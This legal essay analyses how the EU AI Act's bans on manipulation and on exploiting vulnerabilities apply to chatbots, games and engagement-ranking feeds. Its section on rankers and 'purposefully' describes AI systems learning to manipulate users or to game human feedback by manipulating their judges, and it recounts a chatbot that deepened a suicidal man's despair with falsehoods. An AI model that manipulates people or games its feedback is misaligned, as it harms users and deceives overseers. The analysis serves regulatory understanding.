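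There is a decent case for the threshold. Without it, the Act's heaviest fines would apply to trivial manipulation. Consumer and data protection law also still apply to whatever falls below it. But the threshold means that some systems may lawfully manipulate people, and the Guidelines give examples. One is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel stressed and uncomfortable for a while, but the benefits to their health outweigh this. Another is security training that tricks employees with fake phishing emails, exploiting their biases without their knowledge, so that they learn to recognise real ones.

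### Likely harm and its causes

The ban can apply before anyone is harmed, if harm is reasonably likely. The Commission wants authorities to judge that likelihood objectively, using accepted technical and scientific criteria. They should consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent it. The harm doesn't have to be imminent, which matters for addiction-like behaviour that may take a long time to cause harm.

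The Commission encourages companies to explain how their systems work, give users proper controls, comply with other relevant laws and follow industry standards. The ban does not separately require these measures, but they can decide a case because a system with good safeguards is less likely to harm anyone.

This reasoning works best before anything has gone wrong. A provider might test its system carefully and add every sensible safeguard, yet the system could still manipulate a user into serious harm. The ban covers a system that "causes" significant harm as well as one that is reasonably likely to, and its text contains no exception for providers that took every reasonable precaution. Recital 29's exclusion for outside factors doesn't help the provider if the system itself caused the harm. The Commission would probably still give the provider credit for its precautions, but a court might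 not.

Proving what caused the harm may be even harder than proving that the harm is significant. Leiser expects proving causation to be "arduous". García Majado adds that when authorities act before any harm has occurred, they must judge how likely it is from few facts, which leaves them a great deal of discretion.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* describes a case from before the Act existed as an almost textbook example of AI manipulation. In March 2023, reports emerged that a Belgian man had killed himself after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The chatbot had reinforced his despair about the climate and told him, falsely, that his wife and children were dead. His widow believes he would still be alive without it. But he was already unwell and in despair when he turned to the chatbot, so a provider facing such a case today would surely blame his illness.

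Under the Act, that defence seems to fit Eliza's case less well than the Guidelines' example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider doesn't know about and that lie outside their interactions with the system. The man talked to the chatbot about his fears for weeks, and it responded to them. A provider of such a chatbot should also be able to foresee that some users will be in despair.

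*Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests lowering the standard of proof, so that it would be enough to show that an AI system contributed to the harm alongside other causes, such as a mental illness. The Guidelines arguably allow this already, since they require a "plausible" causal link and do not say that the system must be the only or main cause.

Plausibility still requires evidence, and the company holds most of it. The Commission says that a system's opacity or transparency may affect the conclusion about causation, but doesn't say in which direction. It would be perverse for a company to benefit from running a system that nobody could understand, but an authority that can't see how a system works may struggle to show that it caused anything. *Cognitive Freedom and Legal Accountability* (2025) proposes real-time audits to detect manipulation, which would help, but the manipulation ban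 doesn't require them.

### Where does persuasion end?

The manipulation ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. As the Commission describes it, persuasion involves being open about what the system aims to do and how it works, giving people accurate information, and leaving them able to weigh it and choose freely. It can appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

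The Guidelines illustrate the difference with two systems that read customers' emotions. The first does so with the customers' knowledge, to give them better support, and counts as persuasion. The second does so secretly and offers customers products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. This counts as manipulation, but the ban would apply only if significant harm were also likely.

Much ordinary advertising would not meet the Commission's description of persuasion, since advertisements rarely explain how they work on people. That alone doesn't make them illegal, because an influence can fall short of ideal persuasion without being manipulative in the Act's sense, and even a manipulative influence is banned only if it meets every other condition of the ban. Recital 29 also says that common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising should not "in themselves" count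 as harmful manipulation. This wording protects advertising as a practice, but particular advertisements can still be challenged.

A technique that would otherwise be manipulative can be lawful if users consent to it. The Guidelines describe a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster. If the system is open about this and users can freely agree or refuse, it is not manipulative, because they have made an informed decision about the influence itself. It follows that their consent covers only what the company told them, so someone who agrees to subliminal vocabulary lessons has not agreed to subliminal advertisements for the next course.

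Subliminal techniques may also form part of psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, as long as the treatment complies with the law and medical standards, which includes obtaining explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. Parliament's draft had put a therapeutic exemption in Article 5. Franklin and colleagues urged caution about it because the European Medicines Agency did not regulate digital therapies, leaving it unclear who would vouch for them. The final Act mentions medical treatment only in recital 29. This gives less protection to an app that merely calls itself therapeutic, but it doesn't settle who would check such apps.

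The most debatable part of the Commission's account is its claim that AI practices are more likely to fall outside the ban if they comply with laws on transparency, fairness and individual rights, such as the GDPR. FPF concludes that complying with the GDPR and the DSA can help companies demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The danger is that companies will answer every accusation of manipulation by producing their consent forms and risk assessments.

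How much such evidence should count depends on what the other law tests. The UCPD uses nearly the same concept of material distortion as the AI Act and does not require significant harm. A commercial practice that actually complies with the UCPD is therefore unlikely to distort the average consumer's decisions, which is strong evidence that it complies with the AI Act's ban too. The exception is a system that personalises its manipulation so much that the average consumer is the wrong test. Compliance with the GDPR is much weaker evidence, because valid consent shows only that a company may process somebody's data for a certain purpose, not how its system then affects that person's behaviour.

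The Guidelines do not create a safe harbour for companies that comply with other laws. They say only that such compliance makes a practice "more likely" to be lawful under the AI Act, and they state that the same practice can break both the Act and another law. A company can cite its compliance with other laws as evidence, but an authority can reject it if better evidence points the other way.

### The well-being chatbot

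One example in the Guidelines illustrates nearly all of this. A provider launches a chatbot meant to help people live healthily by giving them personal advice on physical and psychological exercises. But the chatbot exploits users' individual vulnerabilities and steers them into unhealthy habits or dangerous activities, such as exercising excessively without rest or water. Some users can be expected to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack. The Commission concludes that the ban applies, even though the provider may not have intended this.

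The provider has put the chatbot on the market, so the first condition is met. It is harder to show that the chatbot uses a manipulative technique, and the Commission largely assumes this by saying that it "exploits individual vulnerabilities". Suppose the chatbot has inferred that a user, Anna, is ashamed of her weight, and brings it up whenever she says she is tired. That is a manipulative technique, because it uses a psychological weakness to override her judgement. If the chatbot instead told everybody that water was unnecessary during exercise, it would be dangerous, but it would look more like a system that makes factual errors. The provider could then try to rely on the Commission's leniency towards incidental errors, although that would be difficult for a product that gives health advice.

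The next condition is that the system distorts a person's behaviour. Anna trains for three hours when she would otherwise have stopped after one. The average user might have laughed off the chatbot's remarks, but the chatbot tailored them to her, so an authority can consider their effect on her specifically. It makes no difference that the provider wanted her to be healthy, because a distorting effect is enough, even if the provider didn't intend it.

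A heart attack is clearly significant harm because it is severe and may be irreversible. If the worst that could reasonably happen were sore legs for two days, the ban would not apply, however manipulative the technique. The causal link is also plausible, because anyone who designs a fitness product can foresee what happens when people exercise for hours without rest or water. The provider would have a better argument if Anna had an undiagnosed heart condition and collapsed during a gentle walk that the chatbot had sensibly recommended.

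Precautions could change the result. The provider might have tested how the chatbot responds to tired users, limited the length of the sessions it can recommend, and stopped it from mentioning anyone's weight. If these measures worked, serious harm would no longer be reasonably likely. The provider could also offer a demanding "boot camp" mode that explains the risks, tells users how the chatbot will push them, and lets them turn the mode off at any time. That would be much closer to lawful persuasion, provided the chatbot used only the methods it had disclosed.

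The Commission ends its example by saying that the ban applies if the chatbot can distort some users' behaviour in a significantly harmful way and the provider has not taken appropriate preventive measures. Taken literally, this would no longer require a manipulative technique and would turn the ban into a general rule against carelessly designed chatbots. The statement makes sense only for a chatbot that already exploits its users' weaknesses, as the one in the example does.

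## When does an AI system exploit a vulnerability?

Suppose that Anna, whom the well-being chatbot shamed into training for three hours, is fourteen. An authority could then use the exploitation ban. It would have to prove that the chatbot exploited a vulnerability that Anna has because of her age, but not that the chatbot used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or that it appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision, both of which are difficult to prove.

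The European Commission's Guidelines again list four conditions. Where the manipulation ban has a condition about techniques, this ban requires the system to exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation. The other three conditions, including the need for a plausible causal link, work in much the same way.

The Commission says the phrase about informed decisions is missing because children and other protected people already have less capacity to make such decisions and can't defend themselves as other adults might. This makes sense because a seven-year-old could never have made an informed decision about a game's reward system, so there is little point in measuring how much the game impaired the child's ability to make one. The omission also means that a company gains less by being open about its methods, since an explanation doesn't help a child who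 can't understand it.

A court could still reduce the authority's advantage. The Guidelines give material distortion the same meaning in both bans and suggest that it involves "a degree of coercion, manipulation, or deception". Read literally, this would require an authority to prove manipulation even under the exploitation ban. But lawmakers required specific techniques and an impaired decision only in the manipulation ban, so a court should be reluctant to add those requirements to the exploitation ban through the definition of distortion.

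### Whom the ban protects

The Act doesn't define "vulnerability". The European Commission interprets it broadly, to include cognitive, emotional, physical and other weaknesses that affect people's decisions or behaviour. But the ban covers a weakness only if it is "due to" a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation.

Age covers children (everyone under 18) and older people. Children find it harder to tell what is real or to see the intentions behind an AI system's behaviour, and they easily become attached to AI companions. The Guidelines set no starting age for older people and say only that they "might" have reduced cognitive capacities or struggle with complex technology. A system that targets confused pensioners with investment scams clearly exploits their age. A 75-year-old accountant whose mental abilities haven't declined is a harder case, and age alone shouldn't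 be enough to show that someone is vulnerable.

The Act takes its definition of disability from the EU's accessibility directive. The definition covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments that, together with various barriers, may hinder people from participating in society on an equal basis with others. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that offers support to people with mental disabilities and uses their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. An app that blind people cannot use does not exploit their blindness, because the app doesn't target that disability.

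The third category, a "specific social or economic situation", is the vaguest. Recital 29 mentions people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, but *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act* (Galli and Novelli, 2024) criticised the recital for leaving unclear whether temporary situations also counted. Under the later Guidelines, the category mainly concerns lasting characteristics, but temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness and migration status may also qualify. "Specific" refers to a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group.

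Loneliness and grievances do not qualify as vulnerabilities because anybody may experience them. That reason is not entirely convincing, since unemployment qualifies and almost anybody can lose their job. The better explanation is that unemployment is an economic position and loneliness is a feeling, even though a lonely person may be much easier to exploit than somebody between jobs.

Ordinary consumer profiling also falls outside the ban. The Commission gives the examples of targeting people by the make and model of their phone, the size of the city they live in, or how much they travel. Such facts may be related to a person's income, but they don't establish that the person is in a specific socio-economic situation.

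### What counts as exploiting

The Guidelines define "exploiting" a vulnerability as objectively making use of it in a way that harms the vulnerable people or others. This leaves open how much information about the vulnerability the system, or the company behind it, must have. Galli and Novelli asked whether a system must use such information, or whether harm to vulnerable people is enough. They contrasted an advertising platform that detects a user's money troubles and bombards them with ads for payday loans with a system that recommends expensive treatments regardless of whether patients can afford them.

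According to the Commission, a lender that uses AI to advertise ruinous loans exploits people in financial distress if it tells the system to find them. The ban also covers targeting low-income postcodes, because a postcode can be a close proxy for poverty. If the system reaches poor people disproportionately only because its training data is biased, this does not automatically count as exploitation. But the Commission does consider it exploitation if the lender takes no appropriate corrective measures after learning that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm.

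The Guidelines' treatment of proxies suits old-fashioned targeting better than machine learning. Someone's phone model is weak evidence of whether they are poor, much weaker than their postcode. But a machine-learning model that combines the phone, the city, travel habits and a hundred other weak signals may identify poor people more accurately than any postcode, without anyone having chosen a proxy. The Guidelines don't address such combinations. It would be odd if a company could avoid the ban by targeting poor people through many weak signals instead of one strong one.

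Recommender systems learn from behaviour and don't need data that labels a user "poor" or "lonely", so what the company knows may matter most for them. The Commission wrote its rule about known harm for discrimination against people in a specific socio-economic situation. It does not expressly extend the rule to age or disability, but the same reasoning applies to them. If a company learns from its own tests that its system seriously harms children and leaves the system unchanged, it can hardly call the harm inadvertent.

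### Addictive rewards and legitimate engagement

Two of the European Commission's examples come close to describing a feed. The first is a game that uses AI to analyse each child's behaviour and preferences, and gives personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage excessive play. The Guidelines call this an addictive reinforcement schedule. A reinforcement schedule is the pattern in which rewards follow actions, and a slot machine's is also unpredictable. The highly addictive game exploits children's lack of self-control, desire for instant gratification and limited grasp of long-term consequences. The possible harms include lost sleep, damaged eyesight, poor concentration, worse results at school and social difficulties.

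The second example is broader. It concerns AI systems that target young users' vulnerabilities and use addictive reinforcement schedules "with the objective to keep them dependent on the service". The Commission says these are particularly harmful for young people and girls, and may cause anxiety, depression, eating disorders and, in some cases, suicidal behaviour. The example doesn't mention feeds, but the research the Commission cites for these harms is a 2020 meta-analysis of adolescents' social media use and depressive symptoms. It would be hard to argue that the Commission was thinking only of games. (An association between social media use and symptoms does not, of course, show that a ranking system caused them.)

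Neither example is conclusive, and the Commission has already contradicted another on the same list. The Guidelines also listed systems that generate child sexual abuse material as an example of harmful exploitation, but in its 2026 review of the bans, the European Commission concluded that neither ban covered such systems, because they do not manipulate children into harmful behaviour. Lawmakers then banned them separately. The Commission's conclusion means that an AI system can harm children severely and still fall outside the exploitation ban if it does not distort the behaviour of the people whose vulnerability it exploits. The addictive examples don't have this problem, since the child is the one who keeps playing or scrolling.

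The same review supports applying the bans to addictive design. Several organisations and individuals had raised the subject in a consultation, and the Commission replied that existing prohibitions, particularly these two, already covered "the most harmful instances". It didn't say which products it meant, and it promised to keep monitoring the problem.

Trying to hold children's attention is not illegal in itself. The Guidelines distinguish "deliberate addictive and exploitative design features" from the legitimate pursuit of engagement, which respects people's autonomy and children's safety and does not lead to significant harm. This distinction is partly circular, because a system that isn't likely to cause significant harm is outside the ban anyway. The word "deliberate" also fits poorly with the Act, which doesn't require intent to distort behaviour if the system has that effect. The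 distinction therefore has to depend mostly on whether the system respects people's autonomy.

One game gives a girl a badge when she finishes a maths exercise and suggests a break after half an hour. Another detects that she is about to stop and releases a rare prize at that moment, because this has kept her playing before. Both games are designed to keep her engaged, and she may enjoy both. But the second uses her weak self-control against her own decision to stop, which can fairly be called exploiting a vulnerability. Whether the ban applies would then depend on the harm, such as whether she regularly loses hours of sleep.

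A feed that uses engagement ranking is harder to classify, because a long viewing session looks similar in the data whether a child is fascinated or can't stop. A system that optimizes for viewing time will learn from both. To show that its pursuit of engagement is legitimate, a company would need evidence that distinguishes the two, such as surveys asking young users whether they had meant to stay, or tests of what happens when the feed offers them a place to stop. The Guidelines don't require such tests, but they do call for a precautionary approach where significant harm to vulnerable groups is possible but uncertain.

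### Vulnerabilities that a system infers or creates

The main objection to the ban is that its list of causes of vulnerability is closed. *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Oxford University Press, 2024) names several groups the list leaves out, including gamblers, people addicted to social media, victims of gender-based violence, and patients without disabilities. The paper contrasts the list with Article 7 of the Act, on updating the list of high-risk systems, which treats vulnerability as a matter of unequal power and includes differences in knowledge and authority. The paper acknowledges that a prohibition needs clearer limits than an instruction to a regulator, but adds that "social or economic situation" is not very clear either.

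The omission matters for feeds because a recommender system can respond to a weakness that nobody has identified. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) describes how this could happen with depression. A depressed user lingers on sad and hopeless posts, and the system, built to maximise engagement, treats this like any other interest and shows more of them. The same process is harmless for somebody who likes taco recipes, but it may deepen the user's depression while increasing their time on the platform, even if no engineer intended it.

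This example illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Strümke and colleagues cite many studies that detected signs of mental illness in people's online behaviour, but also note that such signals can be poor guides to a clinical diagnosis. However, a feed can work without a diagnosis if it has a pattern that predicts what the user will watch next.

The exploitation ban may protect one user but not another who sees the same feed. Depression that lasts for years could qualify as a disability, but a single two-month episode probably would not. Age can matter even more. Strümke and colleagues mention a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, about identifying users as young as 14 who felt "worthless" or "insecure". If a system used this kind of inference to push extreme diets at a 14-year-old, an authority could argue that it exploited a vulnerability due to age. A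 24-year-old who had the same feelings and saw the same posts would fit none of the three categories.

Targeted gambling advertising raises a similar difficulty. *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement*, an article on enforcing the Act through the courts, treats it as one of the contentious areas. A gambler who is deep in debt is in a protected economic situation, and an advertisement that promises a way out of debt exploits that situation. If the system exploits the gambler's compulsion to bet, the vulnerability comes from the addiction, and the debt may be irrelevant.

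Galli and Novelli proposed to close the gap by treating a person's interaction with an AI system as a "specific social situation". The ban could then cover vulnerabilities that a system's own design creates, such as an adult's dependence on a companion chatbot. But every user interacts with the system, so under this reading the list would barely limit the ban. The Commission's later definition is narrower and requires a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group.

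There are arguments for keeping the list closed. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026) warns that vulnerability changes over time, and that companies trying to shield vulnerable people might collect or infer even more sensitive data about them. The concern about data is serious for a shop that knows little about its customers, but weaker for a platform whose recommender system already learns from users' pauses and taps.

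The European Commission says the manipulation ban can protect people whom the exploitation ban's list omits. It says this expressly about loneliness and about purposefully manipulative practices that use the weaknesses of other groups. This is a safeguard, but for the depressed adult, an authority would have to prove two things that the exploitation ban does not require: that the feed used a prohibited technique, and that it appreciably impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. If the feed merely learned to supply sad videos, the technique could be very hard to identify.

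### When both bans seem to fit

The Guidelines tell authorities to decide which ban applies by looking at the dominant aspect of the practice. If a system works on people regardless of their vulnerabilities, the manipulation ban takes precedence, although the authority should still consider the particular effects on vulnerable people. If the system targets a protected group or aims to exploit its vulnerabilities, the exploitation ban applies instead. Flashing images too quickly for shoppers to notice would fall under the manipulation ban, while aiming insurance offers at older people with reduced cognitive capacity would fall under the exploitation ban.

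Despite this division, the exploitation ban can cover a feed that ranks posts by the same formula for everyone. A platform might argue that only the manipulation ban, with its additional conditions, can apply because its system works on adults and children alike. The Act doesn't support that defence, because nothing in Article 5 makes the bans mutually exclusive and the exploitation ban does not require a system to affect only vulnerable people. A shared formula can still learn to exploit one child's difficulty in stopping, and the child should not lose the ban's protection because the feed also keeps adults awake.

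## Can ranking for engagement be a manipulative technique?

The manipulation ban covers a feed only if the software behind it is an AI system and uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Most large feeds clearly run on AI. It is much harder to say whether they use such a technique, because they mostly show people things that other people made, and because a feed could come to manipulate its users without anyone at the company intending it.

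### Is a recommender system an AI system?

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, has explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An engagement ranker produces at least two of these outputs, since it predicts how a user will respond to each post and recommends the posts with the highest scores.

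But a system that makes recommendations isn't an AI system unless it infers how to make them. Recital 12 excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with software that decides asylum claims. The software is an AI system if it learned from data how to decide them, but not if it applies rules that people wrote, even if the rules are complex and the stakes are high.

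The same distinction separates a learned ranker from a simple popularity list. A page of "today's most liked videos" sorts videos by number of likes, which is a rule somebody wrote, so the manipulation ban can't apply to it, even if people find the page hard to leave. X's ranker is different because its neural network learns its predictions from data. X's engineers choose the weights by hand, but the system infers most of what determines the order.

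Some systems fall in between, and the European Commission addresses them in separate guidance, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems*, the definition includes deep learning and reinforcement learning but leaves out basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction systems. A shop's system that forecasts next week's sales from each product's past average and lists the likely bestsellers first would probably fall outside it.

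Hermanns and colleagues expect the answer to be obvious in most practical cases, because most of the systems in question learn from data. A large platform that uses engagement ranking is therefore very unlikely to win on this point. It could put its feed outside the ban by replacing engagement ranking with chronological order.

### Is choosing other people's posts a technique?

The Act doesn't define "technique", so a platform could argue that a technique is something extra a system does to a user, such as flashing an image, and that placing one person's video above another's is ordinary editing. On this view, only the features around the posts could be techniques, such as autoplay, which starts the next video unless the user stops it, and infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so that the user never reaches the bottom of the page.

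The European Commission's Guidelines treat "dark patterns", interface designs that mislead people or push them into doing things they didn't intend, as examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques when the designs are likely to cause significant harm.

If only interface features counted as techniques, however, a platform could try to avoid the ban by treating autoplay and its ranker separately. It would say that autoplay is a fixed rule and therefore not AI, and that the ranker is AI but doesn't use a technique. This argument should fail because, as Hermanns and colleagues explain, an AI system consists of a model and the components people need to use it, such as an interface. The ranker that picks the video and the autoplay feature that starts it can therefore belong to the same system.

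There are also good reasons to think that selection alone can be a technique. Leiser describes an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues, who used a questionnaire to measure which kinds of persuasion worked best on each participant. The participants, who were trying to snack less between meals, then received text messages without knowing that these contained persuasive content. Those whose messages matched their profile cut down more than the others, and the difference came from which message each person received.

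The order of recommendations can also exploit a bias. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which the Guidelines cite, describes a hypothetical recommender system that draws users into a long video series. They keep watching because they have already put in so much time, although they are no longer very interested. The system can exploit this sunk cost fallacy even if none of the videos is manipulative.

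One of the European Commission's own examples also suggests that selecting content isn't automatically outside the bans. An online music platform infers its users' emotions and recommends songs to suit their moods, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission says the bans don't cover this platform because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. If choosing songs could never be a manipulative technique, the Commission could have given that simpler reason. The example isn't conclusive, though, because the platform also uses emotion recognition.

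Leiser goes further and argues that the AI Act is better suited to this problem than the DSA. Leiser and Cristiana Santos divide deceptive designs into three types. "Dark" patterns, such as pre-ticked boxes, are visible to anyone in the interface, while people tend to notice "darker" ones only afterwards. The "darkest" are in the system's architecture, where algorithms personalise what each user sees. Leiser criticises the DSA's ban on dark patterns because it covers only the interface and ignores the architecture beneath it.

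Leiser's list of architectural techniques is very broad, though. It includes network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join, but an authority could hardly call a platform manipulative for being popular. Similarly, every feed selects what to show, so counting selection as a technique does little to show whether a given feed is manipulative.

### How a ranker can learn to change its users

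Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They focus mainly on manipulation that no designer intended, which is the most likely kind in a feed.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. For a feed, the reward might be the number of minutes a user watches. The posts on the screen today affect the user's tastes, habits and mood, and these affect how long the user watches tomorrow. If training maximises the total reward over many sessions,

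total reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the reward from the first session and T is the number of sessions, then changing the user can be a good way to increase the total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ben always watches cooking videos for 10 minutes per session. At first, he watches videos of people arguing for only 6 minutes. But watching them gives him a taste for them, so each session of arguments lasts 2 minutes longer than the previous one, up to a maximum of 16.

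| Sessions | Total minutes if Ben sees only cooking | Total minutes if Ben sees only arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 130 |

A ranker that maximises Ben's viewing in the next session shows him cooking videos, while one that maximises his viewing over ten sessions shows him videos of arguments from the start. He likes the arguments less, but they turn him into somebody who watches more. The system can learn this from enough data showing that this sequence of videos increases total viewing time, without any concept of Ben's tastes.

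Ben's change of taste isn't necessarily bad for him. If the second column were about astronomy, the figures could be the same, and he might be grateful for the new hobby. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that chooses the order of maths exercises. Such software is supposed to change what students believe, so an incentive to change people is not enough to make a system manipulative.

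A system also doesn't always follow its incentives, since it may have too little data or training to find the strategy they reward. The ranker described in X's documentation predicts fairly immediate responses, such as likes and replies, so Ben's example doesn't describe it directly.

Short-term rewards can also cause problems. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait, which is some evidence that rankers had learned to favour them. They acknowledge that social networks and supply and demand could also explain why such posts spread. In 2023, several platforms seemed to be considering a move to longer-term measures of engagement, partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues point out that this could make slower and less visible manipulation more likely.

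A similar pressure can arise even if the ranker only predicts the next click. Engineers repeatedly retrain it and adjust its settings. If they keep the versions that make the most money over several months, they may end up selecting for long-term changes in users that the ranker was never trained to produce.

### What does "purposefully" require?

According to paragraph 69 of the European Commission's Guidelines, a system can be purposefully manipulative without anybody intending it. The paragraph describes two ways a system might learn to manipulate people. It might learn from training data that contains many examples of manipulation, or through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a system's outputs and training rewards the ones they approve of. A system can "game" this feedback process by manipulating the people who judge its outputs.

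The paragraph doesn't mention feeds, and it cites Carroll and colleagues only on training data. But they also count clicks and watch time as human feedback that a system can game. If a chatbot that learned to flatter its human judges can be purposefully manipulative, it seems that a feed that learned to exploit its viewers can be too.

The same paragraph exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company has taken appropriate precautions. A platform would say that any manipulation by its feed is incidental to trying to show people what they like.

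Carroll and colleagues use "incidental" more narrowly than "unintended". They contrast a system that manipulates incidentally, for example by random chance, with one that does so in a systematic pattern to achieve a particular outcome. It would be incidental if a feed happened to show an anxious user a frightening video late at night, but not if the feed had learned that such videos keep anxious users awake and watching, and showed them night after night. Nothing shows that the Commission took the word from this paper, but the narrower meaning makes much better sense of the paragraph. The rule is about unintended manipulation, so an exception for everything unintended would leave it with nothing to cover.

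The second half of the exception is odd, because a provider's precautions are weak evidence of whether its system's behaviour has a purpose. In practice, though, it gives companies a reason to look for manipulation and correct it. Their precautions would need to fit the problem. X, for instance, gives a large negative weight to the chance that a user will tap "not interested". This helps with posts that people reject, but much less with posts that they can't stop watching, because they may never tap "not interested" on those.

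Carroll and colleagues review several tests that could help an authority tell whether a system has an objective aim to manipulate. Under Ashton's test, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A feed meets three of these conditions: it could have shown other posts, it records whether the user stays, and longer viewing increases its reward. Whether it "foresees" anything is much harder to establish, because any model of the world it has is hidden inside the network.

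Intent can also be assessed from behaviour. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would adapt if its actions affected the world differently. An authority with access to a ranker could test this in a simulation by changing the simulated users so that frightening videos no longer kept them awake, then retraining the ranker. If the ranker switched to whatever now kept them up, this would suggest that its choices are directed at keeping people up. The strength of this evidence would depend on how closely the simulated users resembled real ones, and Carroll and colleagues stress that there is still no consensus on how to measure intent.

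A court might reject the Commission's reading of "purposefully". In ordinary language, the word describes how people act, not statistical models. The Commission's reading also means the word excludes little, because almost any systematic pattern that a ranker learns will serve its training objective.

A court could give the word "purposefully" more meaning by focusing on what the company knows. A platform that unwittingly trains a manipulative ranker may not be acting purposefully, but it would be if its own tests then revealed the manipulation and it kept the ranker because engagement was up. The Guidelines treat known discrimination in a similar way under the exploitation ban. This reading would cover fewer systems than paragraph 69 does, and it could give companies a reason not to run tests. A court could reduce that risk by also considering what a company should have known.

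An authority could also try to avoid the problem by calling the ranking subliminal, since "purposefully" doesn't apply to subliminal techniques. This might work under the Commission's broad definition, since few users know how a ranker influences them. It would fail under the traditional definition, because users can see the posts.

### The case for covering engagement ranking

EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, took the most confident view in a November 2025 report, saying that Article 5 prohibits recommender systems that use addictive or deceptive design, such as nudges that exploit people's emotions or habits to keep them engaged. This goes too far because it leaves out the requirement of significant harm. Hermanns and colleagues say more cautiously that the ban "could affect" recommender systems in social media and advertising, depending on when their effect on behaviour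 becomes material.

On 5 February 2025, three days after the bans began to apply, the Dutch consumer foundation SOMI filed class actions in Germany against TikTok and X over what it called manipulative and addictive design. The actions rely on the AI Act, the DSA and data protection law. But according to EU DisinfoLab, the AI Act claims mainly concern risk management and transparency. Those duties apply chiefly to high-risk systems, and lawmakers dropped the proposal to put large social networks' feeds on the high-risk list. The cases may therefore clarify Article 5 less than their publicity suggests.

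Those who argue that the ban covers recommender systems often start from the words "objective or effect". Under this wording, a system can be banned without any intent to distort behaviour, but it must still use a prohibited technique, so the wording alone doesn't show that ranking for engagement is banned.

The references to addiction in the European Commission's Guidelines have the same limitation. The Commission's discussion of the manipulation ban mentions addiction-like behaviour and the harm that addictive design can do, which makes it difficult for a platform to claim that compulsive use is outside the Act's scope. But those passages are mostly about harm and how long it takes to appear. They don't establish that a system people use compulsively must have used a manipulative technique.

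The argument from covert influence is better, because it concerns the technique itself. Most people know that software picks the posts in their feed. Far fewer know that it may measure how long they pause over a post, or know which of their weaknesses it has detected. Carroll and colleagues suggest that many AI systems may already count as covert simply because people understand them so poorly. But they also ask whether a system is covert only if people are unaware that it is operating, or also if they don't know how it makes decisions or how it was trained. If ignorance of the training process were enough, nearly all AI would be covert.

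Recital 29 supports a stronger argument, because it includes influence that people notice but can't resist. That fits compulsive scrolling rather well. Someone may know that the feed is meant to keep them watching, decide to stop at eleven, and still be watching at one in the morning. Carroll and colleagues would classify influence that people notice but don't agree to as coercion, and reserve "manipulation" for covert influence. The Act doesn't make that distinction, which makes it easier to argue that the ban covers feeds.

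The comparison with dark patterns is also fairly strong. If a misleading button can be a manipulative technique, then a ranker that exploits the same bias more effectively presumably can be too, even though users can't see it at work. The comparison fails for an ordinary ranker that only predicts what people like, because such a ranker has no equivalent of the misleading button.

### The case against

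Most of the arguments against covering recommender systems also come from the European Commission's Guidelines. Paragraph 57 calls for a narrow interpretation of all the bans, and a platform would argue that counting the order of posts as a "technique" is too broad. This argument has some force where the Act's wording is open to interpretation. For example, it supports the traditional meaning of "subliminal" and a stricter meaning of "purposefully". But even a narrow interpretation has to follow the Act's wording, which contains no exception for feeds. The Commission evidently saw no conflict between paragraph 57 and its view that a system can learn to manipulate without anyone intending it.

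A court would also consider the purpose of the bans, which FPF identifies as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions. A ranker that exploits people's inability to stop undermines that purpose even if it shows them no hidden images.

Paragraph 128 is the most useful passage for platforms because it mentions recommendations directly. Under it, an AI system engages in persuasion if it makes personalised recommendations based on "transparent algorithms and user preferences and controls". Since the manipulation ban doesn't apply to lawful persuasion, a platform might claim that the ban doesn't cover its feed.

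That depends on whether the feed fits the description, and many do so only partly. X publishes its code and weights, but the process it documents doesn't let users change the weights. Most platforms disclose less. The word "preferences" is also a problem. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* objects that companies call people's behavioural tendencies their "preferences" when the two often differ. A recovering alcoholic may click on a whisky advertisement without wanting to see more of them, and a ranker that learns only from clicks can't distinguish that click from one that reflects what the user wants.

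Paragraph 128 therefore protects feeds that are open about how they work and give users real control. Other feeds are not necessarily manipulative. The Commission's accompanying example of manipulation is a system that uses imperceptible images, and the typical feed lies somewhere between that and a protected feed. A platform that explains its ranking badly loses a good defence, but an authority would still have to prove that it uses a prohibited technique.

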